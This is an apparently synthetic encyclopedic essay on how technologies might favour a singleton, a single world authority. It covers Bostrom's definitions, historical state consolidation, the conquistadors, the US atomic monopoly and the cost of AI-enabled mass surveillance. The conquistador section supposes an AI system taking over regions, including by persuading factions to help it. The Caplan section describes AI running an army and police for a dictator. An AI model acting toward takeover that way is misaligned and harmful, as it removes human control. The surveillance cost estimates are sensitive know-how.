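# Technological Mechanisms Claimed to Favour the Formation of a Singleton

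## What is a singleton, and how could a technology favour one?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member, and used it to discuss the long-run future of intelligent life. The present world is not a singleton, because nearly two hundred states claim final authority over their own territory, several hold nuclear weapons, and the United Nations has no force of its own to overrule the strongest.

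Some writers think technology could favour a singleton in four main ways. Surveillance could become so cheap that one authority could watch everybody. AI systems could carry out orders that soldiers and police might refuse. Intelligence could have economies of scale, so that the largest operator of AI gets more out of each unit of computing than smaller operators do. The first party to develop some powerful technology could use its head start to shut everyone else out. Each of these could also work against a singleton if the technology spreads to everyone or makes small powers harder to conquer.

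### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, attributed two powers to the agency at the top of a singleton. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Because these are abilities, an agency that could tax the whole world but chose not to would still qualify.

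This makes the concept broad enough to include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine (one that far exceeds human intellectual ability), as long as nobody else could threaten the machine or thwart its plans. Bostrom added the case of a human mind that is copied into a computer and enhanced until it is superintelligent, and then takes over the world.

Other examples have no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, Bostrom would count those values, together with everyone who embraces them, as an agency in his broad sense and therefore as a singleton. A moral code could also spread under which followers give each other preferential treatment. If enough people adopted it and could tell who complied, outsiders would be at a disadvantage, and self-interest would lead them to join until the code was universal.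 The code would amount to a singleton if it were prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world.

A singleton could contain a great variety of people who pursue their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. If it were a superintelligent machine, it might enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise stay almost invisible to the people living under it. According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems. The standard example is an arms race, in which every party would prefer to stop but none can safely stop alone.

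The wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines humanity as a singleton if it behaves roughly like a coherent agent. This is easier to satisfy than Bostrom's requirement of two powers. A group of states that cooperated smoothly for fifty years might look like a coherent agent, but if any of them could leave and rearm, the arrangement could not prevent threats to its own supremacy.

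Under Bostrom's definition, several singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within its reach. This condition makes no practical difference now, because no independent colonies exist, but it would matter a good deal if people settled space before Earth came under a single authority.

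### The singleton hypothesis

The idea is older than the 2005 paper. In a mailing-list message of September 1998, replying to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Bostrom (1998) defined a singleton as a power that has no external competition and is constrained only by physical nature and its own standards. He also stated a "singleton thesis", that a permanent singleton would form in the non-distant future. Two months later he admitted that he was still looking for a really good definition. He explained that he did not mean a single mind and that the concept had more to do with global efficiency. He contrasted a singleton with the scenario in a paper by the economist Robin Hanson, in which competing colonists burn up the resources of space in a race that is wasteful for all of them.

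When a correspondent suggested that "noncoercive world government" would be a better name for a singleton, Bostrom answered with the example of a population of uploaded minds. A singleton could arrange their world so that it was physically impossible for them to harm one another or steal one another's property, without anyone having to give orders.

The 1998 definition of a singleton mentioned only outside competitors, while the 2005 definition also requires security against internal threats. The prediction also became weaker. Bostrom's 2005 singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, though not necessarily soon or permanently. He thought the hypothesis more likely true than not, and called it an open question.

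His reasons were partly historical, since he saw a long trend towards larger political units, and partly political. Support for a singleton might grow as global coordination problems became more visible, and a catastrophe could speed this up, as when the two world wars produced the League of Nations and the United Nations. He also said that improved surveillance (including reliable lie detection), mind control, communication technologies and artificial intelligence might facilitate a singleton. He named cryptography as an obstacle, but only to singletons that rely on strong central control. Encryption would do little to stop a singleton that arose because everyone had come to share the same values.

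These lists are short, and Bostrom did not argue for the individual entries. He said more about a different possibility, that one agency could gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology (building materials and machines with molecular precision). It could then use its lead to keep others from catching up, especially in technologies important to its security.

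### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* named this kind of lead a decisive strategic advantage. An actor has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", a phrase that Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) takes from the book. Having this advantage doesn't guarantee a singleton, since a state could decline to use it. A singleton could also form without anyone first having the advantage, for instance through the spread of Bostrom's moral code.

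How large the lead must be depends on how capable everyone else is. According to the EA Forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and dominating the world may be much harder than threatening destruction. Several states can already threaten terrible destruction, but none rules the world.

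"World domination" is hard to check for, so *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a series of blog essays by pimpale, proposes a narrower test. An actor has the advantage if it could single-handedly stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than it has, while continuing to develop its own, and if it plausibly has the political will to do so. The second condition departs from Bostrom, who separated having an advantage from being willing to use it. A weapon that would kill 99% of humanity might appeal to a terrorist group, but it is no use to a democracy that would never fire it. The essay's historical example is the early Cold War, when the United States had a large lead in usable atomic weapons. Some senior officers advocated preventive war against the Soviet Union, but President Eisenhower recoiled from the expected number of dead.

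The narrower test is easier to apply, but halting a rival's research does not disarm the rival. A state stuck at today's level of technology would still have today's nuclear warheads, and could use them on the cities of whoever was trying to rule it. The essay acknowledges this, and says that a truly decisive advantage must defeat deterrence by destroying the victim's ability to retaliate, removing its will to do so, or making the retaliation harmless.

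### Three hurdles

Any route to a singleton has to clear three hurdles: getting ahead, overcoming or absorbing rival powers, and preventing internal challenge.

Getting ahead means that some party, whether a state, a company, a machine or a coalition, becomes too strong for outsiders to stop. For a self-enforcing moral code, the equivalent is having so many followers that people do better by joining than by staying out. The main obstacle is diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first holder to others by trade, copying, theft or independent discovery. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) modelled two economies competing in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human work. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their technology, how widely they use it and how much hardware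 they have. Across thousands of simulations with different assumptions, the follower caught up in some runs, while in others a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each improvement speeds the next, was enough to produce dominance but was not necessary. Sytsma assumed that AGI substitutes perfectly for human labour and works reliably, so the simulations are better evidence about which feedbacks matter than about how likely dominance is.

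A leader must then deal with the powers it has left behind. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that being much more powerful is not enough. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but by his account it failed to get the government it wanted in any of the three. His most extreme case is North Sentinel, a small island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have violently repelled attempts at contact.

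The island is weak evidence because, as Mateusz partly concedes, nobody has much to gain from subduing it. Its people also threaten nobody's supremacy, so a singleton could leave them alone and still be a singleton. Afghanistan is a better case because the United States spent twenty years trying to build a lasting government there. But the wars show only that one kind of superiority, under one set of moral and political limits, was not enough. A leader that could replace soldiers and administrators with machines would face different constraints. Absorbing outsiders by consent avoids the problem of conquest, but it requires terms that the strongest of them will accept.

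The last hurdle is internal challenge. Under Bostrom's 2005 definition, a conqueror whose generals could depose it, or whose provinces could secede, has not formed a singleton. Most of the technologies he listed address this problem. Surveillance, lie detection and mind control are chiefly tools for controlling people whom an authority already governs, and he returned to surveillance and mind control when he explained how a singleton might become perpetually stable. He suggested artificial intelligence and nanotechnology as ways for one power to get ahead of the others. He said much less about how that power would then bring under its rule rivals that still have armies and do not want to be ruled.

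### Consolidation inside a state and across borders

The phrase "concentration of power" covers two different processes, which makes that gap easy to miss. Internal consolidation concentrates power inside one state or organisation, while cross-border consolidation reduces the number of independent powers through conquest, economic dominance or agreement.

Suppose someone invents a cheap and perfectly reliable test of political loyalty, and every government buys it. No coup or revolution succeeds again anywhere. Each government's control at home is then as complete as it could be, but there are as many independent powers as before. That number may even be harder to reduce, because no government can now bring down another by sponsoring rebels or bribing ministers. If conquest is also not worth attempting, the result is several permanent blocs, and a singleton is less likely than it was.

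Tighter control inside a state can still favour a singleton if that state leads in AI. Forethought thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world economically, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. Competing companies inside that country would undermine the effort by selling to foreigners. A small group that seized control of the government, and used obedient AI systems to run it, could forbid the sales. If every state had the same degree of internal control, none would gain an advantage over the others.

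### Four tests

Four tests help to show which way a particular technology pushes.

1. Who obtains it? A technology that stays with one holder can produce a lead. One that everybody can buy, copy or steal usually cannot. The answer may change over time, so the length of a monopoly matters as well as its existence.
2. Does it work across borders? Cameras and police databases are most useful where the operator already controls the ground. An economic or military instrument may reach people who never agreed to be subject to it.
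3. Does its power grow faster than its user's size?
4. Does it help the attacker or the defender more? This is the offence-defence balance: how cheap or easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully.

Suppose one state has size 40, two others have size 30 each, and power equals size raised to some exponent. With an exponent of 1, the two smaller states together outweigh the large one by 60 to 40. With an exponent of 3, the large state has a power of 64,000 and the smaller ones 27,000 each, so it outweighs both even if they fight together. The switch comes at an exponent of about 2.4. But if the smaller states merged, their power would be 216,000. Steep returns to size therefore favour the largest state only while the others stay separate, and they give the others a strong reason to merge, so the number of independent powers falls whether the largest state prevails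 or the others combine.

The offence-defence test does not by itself show whether a technology favours a singleton. A technology that favours attack helps a conqueror who alone has it. If many actors have it, small powers can ruin large ones, and a would-be world government has more enemies to fear. A technology that favours defence protects whoever holds territory when it arrives. In a world of many states it preserves those states, but it would also protect a singleton once one existed.

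## Have past technologies reduced the number of independent powers?

People lived first in hunter-gatherer bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and have since added regional alliances and multinational organisations. Bostrom's historical argument for the singleton hypothesis is that extending this trend points to a singleton. The argument depends on the number of independent powers having fallen. It also matters whether earlier technology contributed much to that fall, if new technology is expected to complete it.

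### Counting states and empires

The number of autonomous political units has fallen enormously over several thousand years. The anthropologist Carneiro estimated in his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State* that about half a million existed around 1500 BC, most of them single villages, and he thought this was the highest number ever reached. Villages kept growing and splitting after that, but larger units absorbed them faster than new ones appeared. By 2005, 193 units remained.

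Carneiro thought this depended on whether the losers of a war could leave. In Amazonia they could move away and plant manioc somewhere else, but in the river valleys of coastal Peru, with desert on either side, they had to stay and submit. He did not think better farming was the explanation, because the Kuikuru of central Brazil, whom he studied, got more food from each unit of land and labour than the Inca did, yet lived in one independent village of about 145 people while the Inca ruled some ten million. By his reasoning, the losers of a war anywhere on Earth would now have to submit, because they will have nowhere else to go until people can settle space.

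A plain count of states gives Monaco the same weight as China. The political scientist Rein Taagepera therefore used an "effective number", which gives more weight to large states. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each state's share of the world's land. Four states with shares of 45, 29, 21 and 5 percent have an effective number of 3, because land is about as concentrated among them as it would be among three equal states.

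Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, measured the areas of empires in historical atlases and estimated that the effective number of polities fell from somewhere near a million, before the first states, to 24 in 1995. An exponential curve fits the data fairly well, accounting for 90% of the variance, and reaches a single state in about the year 3800. Using shares of population instead of land gives a looser fit and a date of about 4300. Taagepera thought it highly unlikely that a world state would appear even briefly before 2600.

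Other projections of when a world state would form give very different dates. According to Taagepera, Naroll in 1967 gave a world state an even chance by 2200, assuming that the Soviet Union would not shrink, and Carneiro in 1978 projected one for about 2300. In *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) projected dates of 3700 based on area, 5000 based on population, and 4600 when they also used the size of the largest state. They warned that projections are not predictions, and the dates, which span 2,800 years, vary too much to show when a singleton might form. Taagepera also admitted that nobody had yet quantified the mechanism behind the trend.

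The population figures fit Bostrom's argument less well than the land figures. Taagepera's curve for land gives an effective number of about 29 in 1995, and the actual number was 24, so land was slightly more concentrated than the curve predicted. His curve for population gives about 6, but the actual number was 15. Measured by population, the world reached an effective number of about 5 around AD 100, returned to that level after 1800, and then became more fragmented. A singleton has to govern people, and by this measure there has been no lasting progress towards one since about AD 100.

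Part of the trend in land area may also be impossible to repeat. Taagepera noted that empires often broke size records by claiming deserts, steppe and tundra where hardly anyone lived. Nearly all such land now belongs to some state, so setting a new record would require taking land from other states.

The count of states has risen since 1945, when the United Nations had 51 founding members. It now has 193, according to its *UN Member States on the Record*. But 1945 is a misleading starting point for measuring fragmentation, because European empires still ruled much of Africa and Asia then. The political scientists Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths counted about 219 states in 1820, according to the Asian Review of Books' review of their book *Before Colonization*. The register that scholars commonly use lists 23 for that year, all in Europe and the Americas, mainly because it requires a state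 to have had senior diplomats from both Britain and France.

The number of states fell from over two hundred in 1820 to a low point around the First World War, then climbed most of the way back. Griffiths (2025) wrote in *Colonization* that the disappearance of hundreds of African and Asian states "may be the largest state extinction event in history". Steamships, modern rifles and quinine against malaria all helped the colonisers. Colonisation is probably the best example of technology reducing the number of independent powers, but several European states had the technology at once, and they built several rival empires.

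Those empires then broke up. Cederman, Girardin and colleagues find in *Nationalism and the Transformation of the State* that the average state lost half its territory over the twentieth century. They attribute this to nationalism, the doctrine that each nation should have its own state. Nationalism helped to unify Germany and Italy in the nineteenth century, but since then it has mostly split states up. Gleditsch, reviewing the book by Taagepera and Nemčok, objected that it left out the norm against conquest that took hold after 1945. Large states have gained little territory since then, except through a few mergers, and he expected more splits rather than big expansions.

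### Why technology changes the size of states

In *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore model the size of countries as a trade-off. Large countries can share the cost of government among more taxpayers, but their people differ more in what they want. In the model, people are evenly spaced along a line and each country has its government in the middle. Distance from the government represents both physical distance and disagreement with it.

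If the government has a fixed cost k, each person in a country of size s pays k/s. The average person lives s/4 from the middle, so if people lose b for each unit of distance, the average loss is bs/4. The total, k/s + bs/4, is lowest when s = 2√(k/b). A fourfold rise in the fixed cost of government therefore doubles the best size for a country, as does cutting b to a quarter. Alesina and Spolaore found that voters would choose smaller countries than this, because people near the borders pay the same taxes as everyone else but benefit less.

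Technology can change either quantity. Expensive weapons raise k, because even a small state must buy some to survive. Better transport and communications lower the part of b that comes from physical distance. Neither does much to reduce people's dislike of being ruled by foreigners.

A large country is also a large market. When other countries impose high tariffs, a small country can sell only to its own citizens and stays poor. With open trade it can sell to everyone, so a region has less to lose by becoming independent. Container ships and the internet therefore make it easier for small states like Singapore to prosper, which partly contradicts the standard expectation that technology brings a world state closer by connecting the world. Lake and O'Mahony (2009), in *Territory and war*, reported that average state size nearly doubled between 1816 and 1876 and then contracted over the twentieth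 century. Their explanation emphasised economies of scale, economic openness and type of government. Trade could also break states apart in earlier times. Butcher and Griffiths describe how pepper exports from northern Sumatra gave dozens of local rulers enough money to escape the control of the Sultanate of Aceh.

#### Cannon

The best-known military theory concerns gunpowder. In *War and the Birth of the Nation State* (1973), Bean argued that changes in warfare, including siege cannon that could knock down a local lord's castle, meant that a European state had to be larger to survive. In *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (2012), Gennaioli and Voth built a formal model around the rising cost of war. They say that Europe had hundreds of statelets in 1500 and only a handful of powerful, centralised nation states by 1800.

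Abramson (2016) disputes this history in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*. Using data on all European states from 1100 to 1790, he found that the typical state was still small at the end of the period and that small states were more likely to survive than large ones. He argues that because rulers could hire soldiers and buy artillery, money mattered more than population, which helped rich trading cities. In the fifteenth century, Venice had 60% more revenue than France.

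*War Did Make States* (Cederman et al., 2023) matched maps of state borders to records of wars between 1490 and 1790 and found that warfare played a crucial role in the expansion of European states. This is compatible with the previous finding, because a few states can grow a great deal by fighting while most stay small, leaving the typical state about the same size. But if gunpowder had made small states unable to survive, Europe should have had far fewer of them by 1790.

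Gunpowder did not unite Europe under one empire. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), the economic historian Philip Hoffman described European politics as a tournament in which rulers fought constantly and spent heavily on improving their guns. They learned from each other, so none kept a large lead over the others, but all gained one over the rest of the world. He attributed Europe's division largely to its political history, including centuries of fighting among small warlords after the fall of Rome and a papacy that worked to stop any emperor from dominating the continent. On this account, gunpowder helped keep Europe divided while helping Europeans conquer other continents.

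#### Roads, relays and telegraphs

The evidence that communications enlarge states is better. Taagepera found a sudden jump in the size of the largest empires around 600 BC, when Persia learned to govern distant provinces partly by sending messages through relay stations. The effective number of states by area, which had never been below 8,000, never rose above 1,300 afterwards. He linked a later increase, after 1600, to the compass and then the telegraph, though he was less sure that it was a separate jump. Butcher and Griffiths found that "interaction capacity", roughly transport, communications and population density, explained centralised rule in the nineteenth century better than war or trade did.

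But a government that can reach its remote provinces can also provoke resistance there. Cederman and colleagues argue that railways and telegraphs affected the timing of nationalist revolts, because imperial governments used their new reach to impose uniform rule on peoples they had previously left largely alone. Several of the European empires that built these networks broke apart within a few generations.

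### The conquistadors

These long averages could hide rare cases in which one small group with better technology takes over quickly. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes several. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz within a few years and gained control of much of the Indian Ocean trade.

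Kokotajlo was struck by how small these groups were and how modest their advantages. They had steel, horses, guns and some experience of conquest, but this was long before the industrial revolution. They also knew little about the places they invaded and sometimes fought each other. He concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer large regions without most of the world's resources or enormously better technology, and that an AI system might do the same.

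The first of two standard objections is that the Spanish did not conquer the Aztecs and Incas alone. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) emphasises the native peoples who fought alongside them. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men. When he returned to besiege it, he had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of allies, many from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Pizarro arrived just as the Inca empire was finishing a civil war.

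The other objection is that disease helped the conquistadors. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital between Cortés's expulsion and his return. An epidemic, possibly also smallpox, had probably killed the previous Inca emperor, whose death started the civil war. After readers pressed this objection, Kokotajlo added the caveat that his lesson might hold only in times of chaos and disruption.

The objection about allies seems weaker than it first appears. Persuading one half of a country to help conquer the other half is a skill, and an AI system might have it. The objection about disease is harder to answer. Albuquerque is Kokotajlo's most useful case here, because European germs gave the Portuguese no such help in India. However, he took ports and sea lanes and left the great inland states alone. He could dominate trade but was far from able to govern the region, so his career is a poor model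 for a singleton.

Kokotajlo also chose only successful conquests. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had similar equipment, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four survived. The three cases show that such conquests are possible, but estimating how likely they are would require counting the failures too. The advantage also did not always last. The Mapuche of southern Chile took up horses and adapted their tactics, and most of them stayed independent until the nineteenth century.

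### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. This monopoly is the closest any single state in modern history has come to a decisive technological lead, and some people wanted to use it to create a world government. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in articles and speeches between 1945 and 1948 that only a world authority with a monopoly on major weapons could prevent an atomic war. He thought the Western powers should press the Soviet Union to join, and threaten war if it refused. He said later that he had expected the Russians to give way.

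The official American proposal, which the delegate Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, was much milder. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy production, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect the rest. It would punish violators, and no state could use its Security Council veto to protect itself. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

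For the Soviet Union this meant opening its territory to inspectors and abandoning its own project while the Americans still had bombs. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones before setting up controls. The plan passed in the UN's Atomic Energy Commission by ten votes to none in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it went no further. Even if it had succeeded, the authority would not have been a singleton, since it would have had no control over taxes, borders or ordinary armies. But it would have held real power over the strongest states, which no international body has today.

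One reason the United States did not simply impose its will was that it had very few atomic bombs. According to declassified American figures, the stockpile was 2 at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Crews had to assemble the early bombs before use, and only a few dozen bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a committee under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industrial capacity, but it did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender and thought the Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe.

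Meanwhile the United States had shrunk its armed forces from about 12 million people to under 2 million. Governing a defeated Soviet Union would have needed an enormous army of occupation, which American voters had shown no wish to supply. President Truman also rejected preventive war in principle. It is hard to say how much his principles mattered, since the military prospects were poor anyway.

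The monopoly was also shorter than American officials expected. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet device was close to a copy. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet project a year or two. Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without it, so perfect secrecy would have prolonged the American monopoly but not made it permanent. By the time the United States had enough bombs to destroy a large country, the Soviet Union had bombs of its own, and the problem became one of nuclear deterrence.

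### When the technology can do the work

In each of these cases the leader had too few people of its own. Cortés needed Tlaxcalan soldiers, and the Spanish ruled both empires partly through local nobles who already knew how to collect tribute. The European colonial powers depended on local soldiers and clerks, many of whom came to prefer independence. The United States could destroy cities but could not have governed them without millions of willing Americans.

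An AI system that replaced soldiers, police and administrators would relax this limit, which no earlier technology did. The failure of the atomic monopoly is therefore weaker evidence against an AI singleton than it looks. In Alesina and Spolaore's terms, such a system could greatly lower the cost of ruling over people who disagree, which relay stations and telegraphs never removed. Past cases do not show whether AI will be able to do this, or how people would resist it.

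The history of the atomic bomb is more informative about how hard it is to keep a lead. The Soviet Union needed reactors, uranium and thousands of skilled workers to use what its spies had stolen. A trained AI model is a file, and a thief who copied it would need only enough computing hardware to run it. A leader in AI might therefore have less time than the Americans had, unless its systems improved so fast that a stolen copy was soon out of date.

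## Can cheap surveillance extend one authority's rule over the world?

Past empires were short of people both to watch their subjects and to police them. To stop a rebellion early, a government has to know who is planning it, and until recently finding out took an enormous amount of human work. AI now does much of that work cheaply. This could help one authority rule everybody, or it could only help each government tighten its hold on the people it already rules.

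### Collecting, storing, interpreting, responding

An authority that watches people has to collect information, store it, work out what it means, and respond, for instance by arresting someone. Collection and storage became cheap first. People carry phones that report their location, and they pay with cards that record what they buy. Responding still mostly requires police officers.

Interpreting surveillance data stayed expensive for much longer than collecting or storing it. The security specialist Bruce Schneier explains why in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (Schneier on Security). A private detective who puts you under surveillance reports where you went, whom you met and what you bought, whereas one who spies on you reports what you said. Computers made the first kind of report cheap, but the second still needed a person to listen to the conversation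 and make sense of it. Governments could search automatically for banned words, but this was crude and easy to evade.

East Germany shows how much labour mass surveillance used to take. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff, roughly one for every 180 of the country's 16 million or so inhabitants, and well over 150,000 unofficial informants. It was probably the densest secret police force in history, but it could not listen to everyone. If each East German talked for an hour and three-quarters a day, hearing all of it would have taken more than 3.5 million people working eight hours a day, every day, or about forty times the Stasi's full-time staff. So the Stasi had to choose its targets, and anyone it had not yet noticed could speak fairly safely.

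Language models remove most of this labour. They can summarise a conversation, sort millions by topic, and answer questions about them. Schneier gives the example of uncovering an organisation by looking for someone who gives similar instructions to several people, then for everyone those people pass them on to. Vision models can turn video footage that nobody would ever watch into descriptions that a computer can search.

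Older police software mostly linked records that shared a name or telephone number, and analysts first had to sort the information into categories. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, language models can work directly on unsorted reports and transcripts, and can identify people from the content and style of their writing. In several recent studies, AI agents matched pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles, and models inferred people's politics from text that did not state them. An official could therefore ask for a list of people who hold a particular opinion.

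This also makes old data more useful. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *The age of spying*, points out that governments were already collecting far more than they could understand, so AI improves existing surveillance even if they collect nothing new. Someone who wrote a careless message ten years ago was safe as long as nobody had time to read it, but if the government kept a copy, AI can now read it.

### What it would cost to listen to everyone

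Interpreting what people say has become cheap, as a rough calculation shows. The psychologist Matthias Mehl and his colleagues had American and Mexican students wear recorders, and estimated in 2007 that they spoke about 16,000 words a day. Later work with more people gave a somewhat lower figure. At 16,000 words a day, a person speaks 5.8 million words a year. Language model providers charge by the token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, so a year of speech comes to 7.8 million tokens.

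In 2025 Google's small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a list price of $0.10 per million tokens read, so reading everything one person said in a year would cost about 78 cents. The table adds the price of a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and of transcribing speech with OpenAI's cheaper transcription model, also at 2025 list prices. It assumes people speak 150 words a minute.

| Task | List price | One person, one year | 340 million people | 1.4 billion people |
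|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts, small model | $0.10 per million tokens | $0.78 | $0.26 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Reading transcripts, stronger model | $3 per million tokens | $23 | $7.9 billion | $33 billion |
| Transcribing the speech | $0.003 per minute | $117 | $40 billion | $164 billion |

The United States spends roughly $100 billion a year on intelligence. Using the small model to read every word its residents say would cost well under 1% of that. Transcribing speech costs far more than reading the text, but emails and text messages need no transcription, and a government could avoid paying a supplier's profit margin by running a free transcription model on its own computers.

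The sums leave out the cost of microphones, networks and acting on what the system finds. They also assume that the government can get the recordings, which encryption and uncooperative phone companies might prevent. But they show that the cost of understanding speech, which limited the Stasi, would no longer stop a rich state, though accuracy is a more serious problem.

### False alarms

Suppose a country has 300 million people and 3,000 of them are plotting violence. An AI system screens everyone, catching 99% of the plotters and wrongly flagging 0.1% of the innocent. No real system is likely to be this good at predicting crimes, but even this one would flag 2,970 plotters and about 300,000 innocent people. Only about 1% of the people it flagged would be plotters, because innocent people far outnumber plotters.

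A second check can fix this if its errors are independent of the first check's errors, meaning that an innocent person who set off the first alarm is no more likely than any other innocent person to set off the second. With the same error rates, the second check would cut the 300,000 innocent suspects to about 300 and keep about 2,940 of the plotters, so about nine in ten remaining suspects would be guilty.

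In practice, errors are often correlated, because people can look suspicious for reasons that would fool any checker. A novelist researching a thriller about a bombing will look as suspicious to the second system as to the first, especially if both learned from similar data. If one in ten of the innocent suspects is like the novelist, the second system will also flag about 30,000 of them, and fewer than one in ten of the remaining suspects will be guilty.

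Having a human do the second check doesn't necessarily help. Just Security warns of automation bias, the tendency to treat a computer's answer as correct, and says that an analyst may fear blame for ignoring a real threat more than for pursuing an imaginary one. The models' confidence is also a poor guide to their mistakes. A study of five models found that they overestimated their chance of being right by between 20% and 60%.

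The number of false alarms also depends on how often the system assesses people. If it reassesses everyone daily, and its mistakes fall on different people each time, it will raise 300,000 false alarms a day, or about 110 million a year.

A dictatorship can tolerate far more false alarms than a democracy, though there is a limit. People obey a police state partly because obedience keeps them out of trouble, and they lose that reason if the police often arrest obedient people. But most responses to an alarm are milder than arrest, such as a warning phone call or a ban on train travel, and these do the government little harm when they target the wrong person.

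The calculation also underestimates how well surveillance prevents revolts, because it treats each plotter as isolated. Members of a movement have to recruit and meet one another, so each gives the system clues about the rest.

### How watching people prevents a revolt

The economist Timur Kuran used hidden preferences to explain why revolutions so often surprise everyone. People who dislike their government usually pretend otherwise, so each underestimates how many others feel the same way.

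Ten citizens might all hate the government but differ in how many others must be protesting before they join. The first will protest alone, the second will join one protester, the third will join two, and so on. If the first goes out, the second follows, and soon all ten are protesting. But if the police detain the first citizen the night before, the second sees nobody protesting and stays at home, and so does everybody else.

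Surveillance therefore works partly by making people afraid to say what they think, so that they never find out how many agree with them. It also lets the police find the few who would be the first to dissent openly. Rulers could also use language models to read private conversations and learn how unpopular the government was, while citizens still did not know.

Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026) describes a slower effect, in which surveillance stops people from trying other ways of living. Same-sex relationships became accepted because some people were willing to live differently while such relationships were still illegal and widely thought immoral. Without such experiments, opposition may never develop enough for the police to detect it.

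However, surveillance did not save the East German government, which knew enough about its opponents but was no longer willing to use force against them. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The Stasi had known about the growing protests for weeks, and the authorities had assembled a large force, but they did not order it to attack. The Soviet Union had made clear that its troops would not rescue the regime, and local leaders did not want a massacre. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

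### Caplan on succession and comparison

Even a government that prevents every revolt may change from within. In an extract from a book chapter on totalitarianism (Econlib, 2005), the economist Bryan Caplan pointed out that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Military defeat ended Nazi Germany after twelve years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China relaxed after Mao.

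Caplan asked whether this was luck or inherent in such regimes. He argued that a totalitarian system can continue only if each new leader is as committed as the last, but potential leaders know something of the outside world and can see that freer countries are richer. A regime could keep this knowledge from them, but it would then fall behind its rivals. Caplan called this the totalitarian dilemma. He concluded that the technologies to fear most were those that solved the problem of succession, and that the greatest political danger was movement towards world government, which would leave no better-run country for comparison.

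According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a page from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Caplan also thought that better surveillance, techniques for controlling behaviour or ways of prolonging leaders' lives could make such regimes more stable.

Caplan argues that unification would make totalitarian control secure. If he is right, a totalitarian state with freer neighbours is vulnerable however many cameras it has, because the pressure comes through its own elite. Its surveillance would become fully effective only once those neighbours had gone. Surveillance might therefore preserve a world government that had come about in some other way, without doing much to create one.

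AI could weaken the dilemma in two ways. 80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could instruct an advanced AI system to pursue the same goals after his death and give it control of the army and police, so there would be no successor to corrupt. A state that relied on AI for research might also need fewer scientists and officials who knew the outside world, so it could isolate its elite without falling behind. An isolated dictatorship might then last long enough to become a serious candidate for world domination.

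In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He admitted that this involved guesswork. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%, after multiplying several numbers it says it is very unsure about. The estimates cover different periods and outcomes, and neither is based on historical frequencies, because no such government has ever existed.

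### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the most detailed proposal for watching the whole world, as a way civilisation might survive an invention that let almost anybody cause mass destruction. He called the system the "High-tech Panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one unseen guard could watch any inmate.

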